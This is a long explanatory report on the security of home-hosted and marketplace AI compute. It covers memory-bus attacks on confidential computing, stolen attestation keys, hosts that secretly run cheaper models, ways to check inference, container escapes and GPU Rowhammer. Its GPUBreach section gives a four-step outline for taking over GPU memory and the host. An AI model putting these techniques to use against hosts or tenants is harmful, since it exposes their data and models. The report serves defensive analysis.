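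TEE.fail, from the same two universities and the company Synkhronix, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The interposer could observe only one of the many memory channels, so the researchers modified the core of the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel and to control when the protected program ran. The attack therefore needs control of the software as well as the hardware.

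| Attack | Target | Equipment | What the attacker needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Access to the motherboard, and presumably software on the machine to read the redirected data | Reading and writing SGX-protected memory, and replay of encrypted data |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Access to the memory slots, and probably control of the operating system | An Intel attestation key |
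| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Access to the memory slots and a modified operating system | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD |

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one opened machine

An interposer exposes data on the machine it is installed in, whereas an attestation key is a short piece of data that anyone can copy and use on a computer with no protection.

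In the example of the 70-billion-weight model, the owner's server checks the processor's signed report before releasing the model's key. A cheat with a stolen attestation key can write the report himself and insert his own public key. The signature is valid, so the server sends him the model's key. If he owns one opened server and 50 ordinary PCs, he could advertise all 50 PCs as confidential nodes.

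Chuang and colleagues took their key from an Intel machine with the highest trust status, which meant it was fully updated. They tested the attack on dstack, a tool from Phala for running programs in Intel's TDX. They also extended it to Nvidia's protected mode without compromising the GPU itself. Customers rely on the processor's report to show that the GPU and the virtual machine belong together. By forging that report, the researchers could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model that passed Nvidia's attestation even though the computation ran outside any TEE. A customer would have wrongly believed that the host could not read the prompts.

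All of Secret Network's validators, the computers that process its transactions, shared one master key. Researchers extracted a private key from a single node and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's data. An operator that protected the disks of 8,000 home nodes with one shared key would have the same problem. Separate keys would limit the loss to what was on the opened node, but that doesn't help much if every node has a copy of the same closed model.

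### What is different about AMD processors

XFRA nodes use AMD processors, which the 2025 attacks compromised less than Intel's. Intel's attestation key passes through main memory, where an interposer can observe the traffic. TEE.fail did not extract AMD's equivalent key, but it recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding to keep the host's software from seeing the encrypted data, but it does not stop someone tapping the wires.

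A signing key from inside the virtual machine could be nearly as useful to a dishonest host. If it is the private key that identifies the machine to its customers, the host could impersonate that one virtual machine and receive their prompts. The customers' checks would succeed because the report from the AMD chip would be genuine. No such attack on an AI service is publicly known, but the possibility follows from what Chuang and colleagues recovered.

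In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a different attack, which used software alone to extract the root seed for AMD's attestation key from EPYC Milan, a server processor generation from 2021. A flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware let the researchers run their own code on its built-in security processor. A second flaw let them read the seed from the chip's fuses, tiny permanent switches set at the factory.

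AMD derives the signing key from this seed and the firmware version. Someone with the seed could therefore presumably compute the key for a fully updated chip, so installing updates would not make that chip trustworthy again. XFRA's servers are probably newer than Milan, since they contain Blackwell GPUs, but SPAN has not said which EPYC model it uses. Older EPYC servers on a marketplace are more likely to contain the affected chips.

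### Who could do this at a house

An ordinary burglar gains nothing from these attacks, because unplugging the node erases the prompts and weights in memory. He could later extract the attestation key from a stolen Intel machine, but he could do the same with a server he had bought. A customer who accepts a report from any genuine chip is relying on every owner of such a chip not to extract its key, including people who bought one for that purpose.

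According to the Ritual developer's post, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. The draft SL5 standard calls for a response to an alarm within 5 minutes, which no police force will reliably manage in a suburb. A resident of a house with an operator's node has more time than a burglar, but he has no administrator password. Secure boot should prevent him from starting a modified operating system, and disk encryption should prevent him from editing the installed one. He would need a second weakness, such as a software flaw or help from someone at the operator.

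He would also have to shut the node down to unplug a memory module. The operator would notice the restart, but a restart alone would hardly look suspicious in a house with power cuts. The node's attestation would then look normal, because the report covers firmware and software but not a circuit board in a memory slot.

A technician who services the nodes is a more serious threat than the resident. He has a reason to open the cabinet, may have an administrator login, and visits many houses. He also works without the cameras and colleagues that would be around him in a data center.

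On a GPU marketplace, the host can open the machine without an accomplice and keep it open for a month. Confidential computing means he needs about $1,000 of equipment and some skill to read a tenant's data, which would otherwise cost him nothing. This helps protect data of little value, such as homework questions, because few hosts would learn to tap a memory bus to read it. It is weak protection for a closed model worth millions, and the host can reuse the equipment on the next customer.

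None of the three studies tapped the memory on a GPU. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are soldered on, which leaves no slot for an interposer, so an attacker would have to work on much finer wires. The weights on the card may therefore be safer than data in the main memory, but that is untested, and Nvidia hasn't said whether the card's memory encryption is deterministic. An attacker might not need to touch the card, though, because the virtual machine handles the model's key and the unencrypted weights while it loads them.

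There is no publicly known case of a criminal or dishonest host using these attacks on a working service. The published demonstrations took place on the researchers' own machines, test networks and setups that handled no real customers' data. This is only moderately reassuring, because KU Leuven's researchers say their method leaves no trace, and a host who used it would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

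### What Intel and AMD replied

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and did not plan to assign a CVE, the standard public number for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds that the later attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and doesn't change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

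The companies consistently exclude physical attacks from what their chips are meant to stop, and no chip can resist every possible attack by its owner. But the exclusion appears in technical papers, while customers mostly hear that even the machine's administrator cannot read their data. That claim holds if the administrator has only software access, but it fails if they can also open the machine, as they can on a marketplace.

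Intel recommends using the integrity mode in its newer Xeons, which attaches a check value to each block of memory so the processor can detect some kinds of alteration. Intel says this gives additional protection against attacks that make two addresses point to the same memory, as Battering RAM does. It wouldn't stop a device that only records memory traffic, because such a device doesn't change the memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair the encryption in current processors with an update, and they expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) also considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

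Some researchers want to replace the hardware altogether. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open designs for chips that never store their secret key. The chip would recreate the key for each use from tiny differences in its silicon, and probing would tend to destroy those differences. Such chips would suit unguarded sites well, but the Ritual developer expects them to take years, with four for the signing chip alone.

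Darkbloom, an Eigen Labs project, already runs AI models on ordinary people's Macs. It relies on Apple's built-in security chip and operating system protections, without hardware memory encryption. The Ritual developer compares its strength to that of a hardened software container, which is a far weaker barrier than a server TEE against a host who attacks from the keyboard. But Apple puts the memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no place to insert an interposer between them.

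### Proving that a machine is in a data center

Since the chips can't resist tampering, several groups have tried to prove that a machine is in a place where tampering is unlikely. Ordinary attestation identifies the chip and its software but not where the chip is. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses the term Proof of Cloud for any cryptographic proof that a machine belongs to a known data center provider.

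In the simplest method, a data center company signs a list of its processors' identifiers, and the customer checks that the chip is on it. Every server processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or the accompanying certificates. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), lets the owner of the hardware sign. Intel had not yet released the tools when the Ritual developer wrote about POE, but Sakurai reports that the company now ships them with its attestation software. According to Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, Google has opened a public registry where customers can look up whether a chip running TDX belongs to Google.

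Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues propose a more thorough method, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It ties the processor's report to a second report from a TPM, a separate security chip for which the cloud provider has issued a certificate. The two reports contain overlapping measurements, so an attacker can't easily combine reports from two different machines. The check also covers the software beneath the virtual machine. But DCEA adds a second chip, which can have its own flaws. Sakurai also cites a delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's report, compared with about 5 milliseconds for his own signed list.

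The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of mostly blockchain companies, sends people to inspect machines. At the first ceremony, members verified five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb (zkVerify, 2025).

| Scheme | Who certifies the machine | Could a home node pass? |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key tied to a cloud company | AMD, for cloud providers registered with it | Only if AMD accepted the operator as a cloud provider |
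| Google's registry | Google | No |
| DCEA | The cloud provider, through the TPM's certificate | No, because no trusted data center would certify it |
| Intel's POE | The owner of the hardware | Yes, as the operator's property, but only with an Intel processor |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Witnesses, with a majority vote of the members | No, because the witnesses would find a house |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that signs for its own machines | Yes, as the operator's property |

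Rezabek and colleagues argue that data centers can be trusted because a cloud provider caught tapping its customers' memory would lose far more in reputation and future sales than it could gain from the data. This argument doesn't extend to a node in a home, because the household has physical access to it and, unlike the operator, has no cloud business to lose.

Passing an ownership check therefore proves less about a home node than about a server in a data center. Sakurai states that the value of his certificates depends on the organization's physical security. A signature from SPAN would show that a processor belongs to its fleet, but not that nobody had opened the cabinet since installation.

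Such a list would still be useful to SPAN. The chip's maker ties each attestation key to one identifier, so a counterfeiter could not pose as an XFRA node with a key from a chip that isn't on the list. He would need a key from a listed processor, and SPAN could remove that processor as soon as it suspected tampering, without waiting for AMD. With four processors per node, 8,000 nodes would need 32,000 certificates. Sakurai measured about 7 milliseconds to issue one, so issuing them all would take less than four minutes of computing.

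Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach identify a weakness in all these schemes. If someone carries a certified machine out of the building, it keeps passing the check until the certificate expires or the owner updates the list. In a data center this requires a corrupt employee or an inaccurate inventory, but in a house a burglar can do it if the operator is slow to cancel the certificate.

Customers who took the 2025 attacks seriously mostly responded by avoiding unguarded machines. Phala, whose software the TEE.fail team had attacked, now advertises that its workloads run only on listed processors in verified data centers. According to the Ritual developer, every blockchain network that published a response either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join without manual approval, but other machines need a vote or a place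 on a list. These networks had set out to let strangers contribute hardware from anywhere, so their restrictions are fairly strong evidence that attestation alone is not enough for a home server with valuable secrets.

### Tampering that stays behind

An attacker with a few minutes at a node could also change something and leave. The change might survive a restart, or even reinstalling the operating system.

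Firmware is one place to hide an attack. It starts the programs that secure boot checks, but it also passes data to the operating system, and the usual checks may not cover all of that data. The BadAML attack exploits tables that describe the hardware to the operating system and contain small programs for it to run. A malicious host can use such a program to read and write the private memory of a confidential virtual machine. The Ritual developer reports that the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced this on a server with SEV-SNP. Intel's TDX can include the tables in its attestation measurements, but the operator must configure it to do so and publish reference values for customers to compare them against.

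BadAML needs no interposer, so a marketplace host could try it using only software. A resident with an operator's node would first have to replace the firmware or the tables. Chip makers offer protections against that, such as Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the firmware before the processor runs it. In a Dell server with AMD processors, protection would depend on what those two companies provide and whether SPAN has turned it on.

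An intruder could also hide in the management controller, a small computer on a server's motherboard that keeps running when the main processors are off. It can restart the server, show the server's screen to a remote administrator and install firmware, and it has its own software and often its own network connection. An intruder who controls it could regain access after the operator has wiped the disks. Confidential computing treats the controller as part of the untrusted host, so it shouldn't be able to read protected memory directly, but it might help a resident gain control of the operating system, which the TEE.fail attack requires.

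Someone could also swap a part. A replacement network card might copy traffic, and an altered disk might keep data that the operator tried to erase. Encryption makes the data unreadable in both cases. GPU attestation would detect a fake or altered GPU, because the signature or the fingerprints would be wrong. Memory modules are harder to check, because they have no comparable secret key to sign with, and an interposer is designed to sit undetected between the module and its slot.

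Because this kind of tampering is possible, restarting a node and checking its attestation after a sensor detects an open cabinet would not show that the node was safe to use again. The operator would have to send someone to inspect the boards, or replace the node and examine the old one elsewhere. Even a false alarm could then require a technician's visit, which gives an operator with thousands of nodes a reason to ignore doubtful alarms.

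## How can a customer tell that a host did the work honestly?

A host on a GPU marketplace can cheat without tapping wires or breaking encryption. He can advertise a better GPU than he owns, register one GPU under many names, or run a cheaper model than the customer paid for. A household with an XFRA node doesn't control the software, so the customer mainly has to trust the operator.

According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, a host can save money on a language model by compressing the weights, skipping layers, ignoring the start of a long conversation or resending an old answer to a similar question. If the host does this only occasionally, the customer can't tell from the text. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also covers hosts that charge for more tokens than the customer received. Its experiments include replacing a Llama model of 70 billion weights with the 8-billion version, which cuts the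 computation by almost nine tenths. At 16 bits per weight, the host could then use one gaming card instead of two 96-gigabyte GPUs.

### The false GPUs at io.net

In the best-known case of falsified hardware, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to the marketplace io.net in April 2024, according to chief executive Ahmad Shadid in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. He called it a Sybil attack, in which a few people pose as many. The marketplace planned to reward GPU owners with its own cryptocurrency token, so people had a reason to register GPUs that didn't exist.

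io.net had recently claimed over half a million nodes on its network. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, io.net's tests left 120,000 "verified" nodes, but cheats had passed those tests too. The final count was about 12,000 real, working GPUs. Some cheats had used virtual GPUs bought from others, and some had used leaked user IDs to add false nodes to the company's public list.

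io.net blocked devices, added a firewall and patched its software. It also introduced a computing puzzle to expose counterfeits, according to the news aggregator CryptoRank. Owners had to restart and update their machines, and those who didn't were cut off along with the cheats. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000. CryptoRank gives 100,000 for the lower figure, but ABMedia's number fits the final count better. That count may be somewhat low, because some honest owners were still offline.

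All these figures come from io.net, which was responding to accusations that it had exaggerated its size. One of its executives said the network still served "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". Twelve thousand GPUs can provide about 8.6 million GPU-hours a month, so if he meant GPU-hours, customers were using about 1% of that capacity at most. A fake GPU could collect rewards for months before anyone gave it work.

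The better-documented cases since then concern models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot AI's tests of companies that offered its Kimi K2 model. Some vendors' versions matched the reference only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model used software tools. These mismatches don't prove fraud, because a bug can also cause them. Anthropic failed for weeks to notice a bug in its own service that kept Claude from choosing the most likely tokens.

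### Testing the GPU

A marketplace could use the timing tests by Monfared and colleagues to expose a GPU that is slower than advertised. One test is to multiply two large tables of numbers, A and B. The marketplace doesn't need to repeat the whole multiplication to check the result, C. It can pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

For tables with 8,192 rows and columns, this takes about 1/2,700 as much arithmetic as computing C. A host who returned random numbers would almost certainly fail the check.

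Monfared and colleagues also test a GPU's memory by filling it with data and timing how fast the GPU can process all of it. If a host claims that a 24-gigabyte card has 96 gigabytes, the card has to fetch the rest of the data from the computer's slower main memory, which causes a detectable delay.

Neither test proves that a GPU is genuine. A host could borrow a better GPU for a scheduled test. He could also use one GPU to answer for ten false names if the marketplace tested them one after another. Testing all his nodes at once, without warning, would make both tricks harder.

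### Giving the same job to several hosts

A customer can also detect a wrong answer by sending the job to two hosts and comparing the results. This doubles the cost, and it works only if the hosts are independent. At io.net, about 90% of the nodes that passed the first tests were apparently not real. If one group had run all of them, it would have received both copies of a job 81% of the time and could have returned the same false answer twice.

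When two hosts return different answers, a referee has to find out which one is wrong. In Allen and colleagues' procedure, each host records a fingerprint of its memory after every step. The referee compares the two fingerprints from the halfway point. If they match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, and then computes that step. Finding the error among a million steps takes about 20 comparisons. The referee can identify the cheat as long as one of the hosts is honest. With language models, however, the single step the referee has to compute may be a huge matrix multiplication.

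### Checking a random sample

It is cheaper to check only some jobs, either by repeating them on a trusted machine or by sending questions with known answers. Suppose the marketplace checks a fraction c of jobs at random and always recognizes a false result. Each dishonest job escapes with probability 1 − c, so a host who cheats on n jobs gets caught with probability

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

| Share of jobs checked | Host cheats on 10 jobs | On 100 jobs | On 1,000 jobs |
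|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Sampling works well against a host who cheats all the time, but if the customer checks only 1% of answers, a host who alters a single important one will escape detection 99 times in 100.

The formula also assumes that the host can't tell which jobs the marketplace will check. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers cheats who recognize published test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Known-answer questions therefore have to look like ordinary work, and the marketplace can't reuse them for long. The marketplace can avoid this problem by repeating ordinary jobs, if it chooses them after the host has returned the answers.

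### When a deposit makes cheating unprofitable

A host caught cheating loses little if they can open a new account for free. Many blockchain-based systems therefore require a deposit, which the host forfeits if caught.

Let s be the amount a host saves by cheating on one job, p the payment for the job and D the deposit. He keeps the saving either way, but with probability c he loses the payment and the deposit. Cheating loses money on average if c(p + D) > s, or

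D > s/c − p

Suppose a job pays 10 cents, a smaller model saves the host 6 cents, and the marketplace checks 1% of jobs. The host's deposit has to be more than $5.90 for cheating to lose money on average. If the marketplace checks only 0.1% of jobs, the deposit has to be more than $59.90. At $5.90 per GPU, the cheats at io.net would have had to deposit $10.6 million for their 1.8 million fake GPUs, and they would have lost it once the GPUs failed a test.

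A small deposit doesn't deter cheating when checks are slow. A host who cheats on 10,000 jobs in a day saves $600, so he still profits if the results of the checks arrive the next morning and he loses a $5.90 deposit. The marketplace could remove that profit without requiring a larger deposit by holding back his $1,000 of pay until the results arrive.

Deposits are also a poor defense when a false answer is worth far more than the computing. If a host could steal $1,000 by changing one answer, and only 1% of answers were checked, the deposit would have to be about $100,000 to deter the theft, and few people with a spare gaming PC would put up that much.

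### Why honest machines disagree

Comparing answers is difficult because two GPUs can give different answers even when both hosts are honest. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With rounding to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives 1,010.

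Different types of GPU divide up long sums differently, which changes the order in which they add the numbers. The order can also change on a single GPU with the number of requests it is handling. This changes the results only slightly, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to pick the most likely token each time.

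Programmers can force every machine to add numbers in the same order. Allen and colleagues describe a software library that does this as part of a system called Verde, and it gets identical results from different types of hardware. But hosts then can't use the fast routines written for their own GPUs. Another system, TAO, lets hosts keep using those routines. It measures how much each operation's results normally vary between machines and treats a difference as suspicious only if it exceeds that range.

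### TOPLOC's fingerprints

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for language models that tolerates small numerical differences. The host runs the model as usual and saves a small fingerprint of its internal numbers. A checker with the same weights then runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model and compares the resulting numbers with the fingerprint.

A Llama model with 8 billion weights produces 4,096 numbers for each token in its last layer. TOPLOC keeps the 128 largest from one token in every 32, because rounding affects large numbers least. It packs their positions and values into 258 bytes. The checker counts how many of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size, and the check fails if more than 38 do. TOPLOC also limits how much the remaining digits can differ.

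| What differed between host and checker | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number (A100 and RTX 4090) | At most 20 |
| Software for one part of the model | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise vitamins | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

These tests produced no false alarms and no missed cheats. The fingerprint takes the host about 0.26 milliseconds per token. Checking is cheaper than generating because the checker can process the whole answer at once, while the host had to write it one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual advantage at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a project that used TOPLOC to train a model with help from untrusted hosts, claims up to 100 times. Even at the lower figure, checking 1% of jobs adds only about 0.3% to the computing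 bill.

TOPLOC's perfect score applies only to the kinds of cheating it was tested on. Ong and colleagues compared 32-bit with 16-bit numbers, but a host who wants to save money today would more likely go from 16 bits to 8 or 4. They acknowledge that the margin between 16 and 8 bits is small. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to TOPLOC's use of one threshold for every model. When they fitted a threshold to each model, they detected 4-bit compression with the same kind of fingerprint from a few tokens.

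TOPLOC also doesn't check where the text came from. A host could let a small model write the answer, or write an advertisement himself, and then run the text once through the correct model to get a valid fingerprint. He still has to own hardware that can run the correct model, but he doesn't have to generate the text with it, which is slower.

### Checking the choice of each token

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, compares the host's tokens with the ones the checker gets from the same model. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest, so answers vary. If the checker and the host use the same starting number, or seed, for the noise, they should pick the same token nearly every time. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched. When tokens don't match, the checker measures how far the host's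 token fell short of the winning score. Rounding causes small shortfalls, while text from another source causes many large ones.

The host sends only his answer, so the method adds no work for him. With 300 tokens, it separated 4-bit compression from honest work almost perfectly. Subtler savings took more text to detect, and the checker needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the host compressed only the model's stored notes on the earlier conversation to 8 bits. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares internal numbers as TOPLOC does, and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression.

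Mixed hardware makes the test less sensitive. For one Qwen model, the test could no longer detect a slight increase in randomness when it had to allow for both A100 and H200 GPUs. Honest hosts who used a different serving program also deviated about as much as some cheats, so a marketplace would have to specify the software as well as the model.

False alarms limit how severely a marketplace can punish a failed check. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their methods at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, an honest host that runs 10,000 jobs a day and has 1% of them checked would fail about one of its 100 daily checks. The marketplace would have to combine evidence from many jobs before taking a host's deposit.

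All of these methods require the checker to have the model's weights, so they suit tenants who supply their own model and anyone using a public one. A customer of a closed model can instead try the method in *One Token Is Enough*, which compares the distribution of the host's one-token answers with that of a deployment the customer trusts, such as the developer's own service. An audit uses at most a few hundred tokens, but a host that recognizes the questions can defeat it.

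### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The model's owner first publishes a short fingerprint of the weights. The host later attaches a proof to the answer, and anyone can check that proof against the fingerprint without trusting a chip maker or owning a GPU. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

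With a cryptographic proof, the host does most of the extra computing. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that a proof has to cover every intermediate number, in a form of exact arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. The zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a Llama model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check.

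Ong and colleagues estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer would take weeks, but they assumed a separate proof for each token. Newer systems prove the whole text together. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because Sable ran on a faster GPU and doesn't hide the weights. If that rate held for a model with 70 billion weights, proving 1,000 tokens would take 34 to 53 seconds. One user might wait about that long for the answer, but a busy GPU could serve many users in the same time. According to Song, FlashProve, which he considers the most efficient full proof system, takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

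Xia and colleagues list one much faster claim, 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100. They note that it comes from a vendor's blog post without peer review, so it needs independent confirmation.

Most of these proofs cover a version of the model converted to whole numbers, which can give slightly different answers from the version customers normally use. Song, an independent researcher, proposes proving random samples of the ordinary computation instead. If a share σ of the work is false and the proof covers k random pieces, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ, the same formula as for spot checks. If half the work is false and the proof covers 105 pieces, cheating succeeds once in 2¹⁰⁵ attempts. Song wants so many pieces because a dishonest provider could secretly try up to 2⁶⁴ proofs and publish one that passes. However, a provider who falsifies just under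 half of the work in every answer stays within the permitted limit.

Proofs that take less computation give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the host commits to all the model's internal numbers, and the checker follows a random path through them from the answer back to the prompt. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, the check takes 12.4 milliseconds, and the process uses about 3.4 megabytes of data. Allen and colleagues say this protects against a host who runs a different model, but not yet against one who invents the internal numbers. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports 98.6 milliseconds to make a proof and 12 to check it, but its method also doesn't prove that the whole computation was correct.

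### Honest work is not private work

None of these checks stops a host from reading the data. Some expose it to more people, because the marketplace has to show the prompt to a second host or a checker.

| Check | What the checker needs | Who can read the prompt, besides the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the job | At least one honest host | Every host that runs it |
| TOPLOC | Weights, prompt, answer and fingerprint | The host and the checker |
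| Token-DiFR | Weights, prompt, answer and seed | The host and the checker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof, the prompt, the answer and the published fingerprint of the weights | The host, and the checker if it is someone else |
| Attestation with confidential computing | Signed reports from genuine chips | The software in the protected virtual machine, unless the host has broken the protection |

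Attestation is the exception because it comes with hardware that hides the data, but most hosts with gaming PCs can't offer it.

The name "zero-knowledge" can mislead customers. The proof hides the host's secrets, such as the weights, from the checker, but it doesn't hide the customer's prompt from the host. *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system, assumes that the provider receives the prompt in readable form. A host could copy every medical question he receives without losing a deposit, as long as he answers each one with the correct model.

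## What can a remote attacker reach through a node?

A remote attacker could run his own program on a node by renting capacity on it, without breaking in. SPAN plans to sell XFRA capacity to cloud companies, which would resell it to businesses and individuals, and GPU marketplaces already rent GPUs to strangers. From a rented share of one GPU, he could try to reach the other tenants, the household's devices, the fleet manager and, through it, the electricity grid.

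The GPU attacks described below require running code on the GPU itself. A customer who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't launch them directly, so an operator that sold only finished AI services would avoid most of this risk.

### Ways to share a GPU

It is safest to give each tenant a whole GPU, which allows 16 tenants per XFRA node. But a small job would leave much of a 96-gigabyte GPU idle, so operators have a reason to split it among tenants.

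With time-slicing, tenants take turns on the whole GPU. Nvidia's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that this provides no memory or fault isolation between tenants. The driver still gives each program its own map of the memory, so a normal program can't directly read another's data. But one tenant can use up the memory or crash the GPU for everyone.

A virtual GPU appears to a virtual machine as a dedicated GPU. Each virtual machine gets a fixed amount of the physical GPU's memory, but the virtual machines usually take turns on its processor.

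Nvidia says Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) can split the chip in the RTX PRO 6000 into four "fully isolated" parts, each with its own memory, cache and computing cores. On the 96-gigabyte card, each part gets 24 gigabytes. According to Nvidia's *MIG-Backed vGPU*, up to three virtual machines can take turns on each part of the Server Edition, or 12 per card. A full XFRA node could then hold 192 virtual machines, though the hardware would separate them only into groups of three.

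| Method | What each tenant gets | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU | All of one card | The main processors, network and host software |
| Time-slicing | Turns on the card | GPU memory, and the effects of a crash |
| Virtual GPU | A fixed amount of memory and turns on the processor | The computing cores and the software that divides them |
| MIG | Its own memory, cache and cores | The card's control processors and driver |

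SPAN promises isolation between tenants but hasn't said which of these methods it uses.

### Leftover data and container escapes

In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf showed that some GPUs did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so one program could read data left by another. On an AMD gaming card, the researchers recovered enough data to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, which issued or promised fixes. The researchers did not find it in Nvidia's GPUs, so it doesn't apply to the RTX PRO 6000.

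In September 2024 the security company Wiz reported a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which connects GPUs to containers. A container is a packaged program that shares the core of the host's operating system with other containers, so it is less isolated than a virtual machine. Wiz found that a malicious container could access the host's files, because the toolkit checked a file path before using it and an attacker could swap the path between those two steps. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and the company released another in early 2025.

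Wiz found a separate flaw in July 2025. The toolkit ran a helper program with administrator rights but let the container set some of the helper's startup options. A container could use these options to make the helper load the attacker's code. The exploit took three lines in the file that builds the container. Nvidia fixed this too, in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

These flaws did not depend on the GPU model, so an XFRA node with an old version of the toolkit would be vulnerable. If each tenant's containers ran inside a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escaped from a container would still be inside their own virtual machine. Gaming PCs on a marketplace may lack this extra layer of isolation, and their owners may be slow to install updates.

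### Rowhammer on GPUs

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row so often that charge leaks from the rows beside it, which may turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Normal access checks don't stop the attack because the program reads only memory it is allowed to read.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), at the University of Toronto, first did this on an Nvidia GPU. *GPUHammer* reports up to eight bit flips across four sections of the memory on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The flips reduced some AI models' accuracy by up to 80%. A single flip can do a lot of damage because computers store fractions using an exponent. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's top bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

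The team's next attack was more serious. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, targeted page tables, the lists the GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into physical locations. The attack works in four steps:

1. The attacker hammers his own memory to find a bit that flips reliably.
2. He fills and frees memory in a pattern that makes the driver put one of his page tables at that spot.
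3. He flips the bit, so that an entry in the table now points to another of his page tables.
4. He edits that second table as if it were ordinary data, and can then read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

Lin and colleagues used this to steal another program's cryptographic keys and to copy a language model's weights. They also altered one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics software, which cut some models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Then they used the GPU to feed false data to its own driver on the main processor, and gained root (full administrator) rights on the whole computer. This last attack benefits an attacker even if he has the GPU to himself.

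The last step worked even with the IOMMU on, the hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can access. The GPU wrote only to areas it was allowed to use, but the driver used the data there without checking it.

Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also corrupt page tables. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a gaming card of the kind people rent out on marketplaces, and gained root access. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that GDDRHammer can't give the attacker root, but the researchers quoted by Schneier say it can. The Toronto team also counts it among the attacks that take over the host when the IOMMU is off.

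### When error correction fails

Nvidia's main advice against these attacks was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra bits with the data so that the GPU can detect and repair errors. On GDDR6 cards, ECC uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC. Earlier attacks spent much of their time reading decoy rows, which divert the memory's built-in Rowhammer defense. GPUThor reads the rows next to its target far more often than the decoys. On four workstation cards, it caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With ECC off, the full takeover took about a minute.

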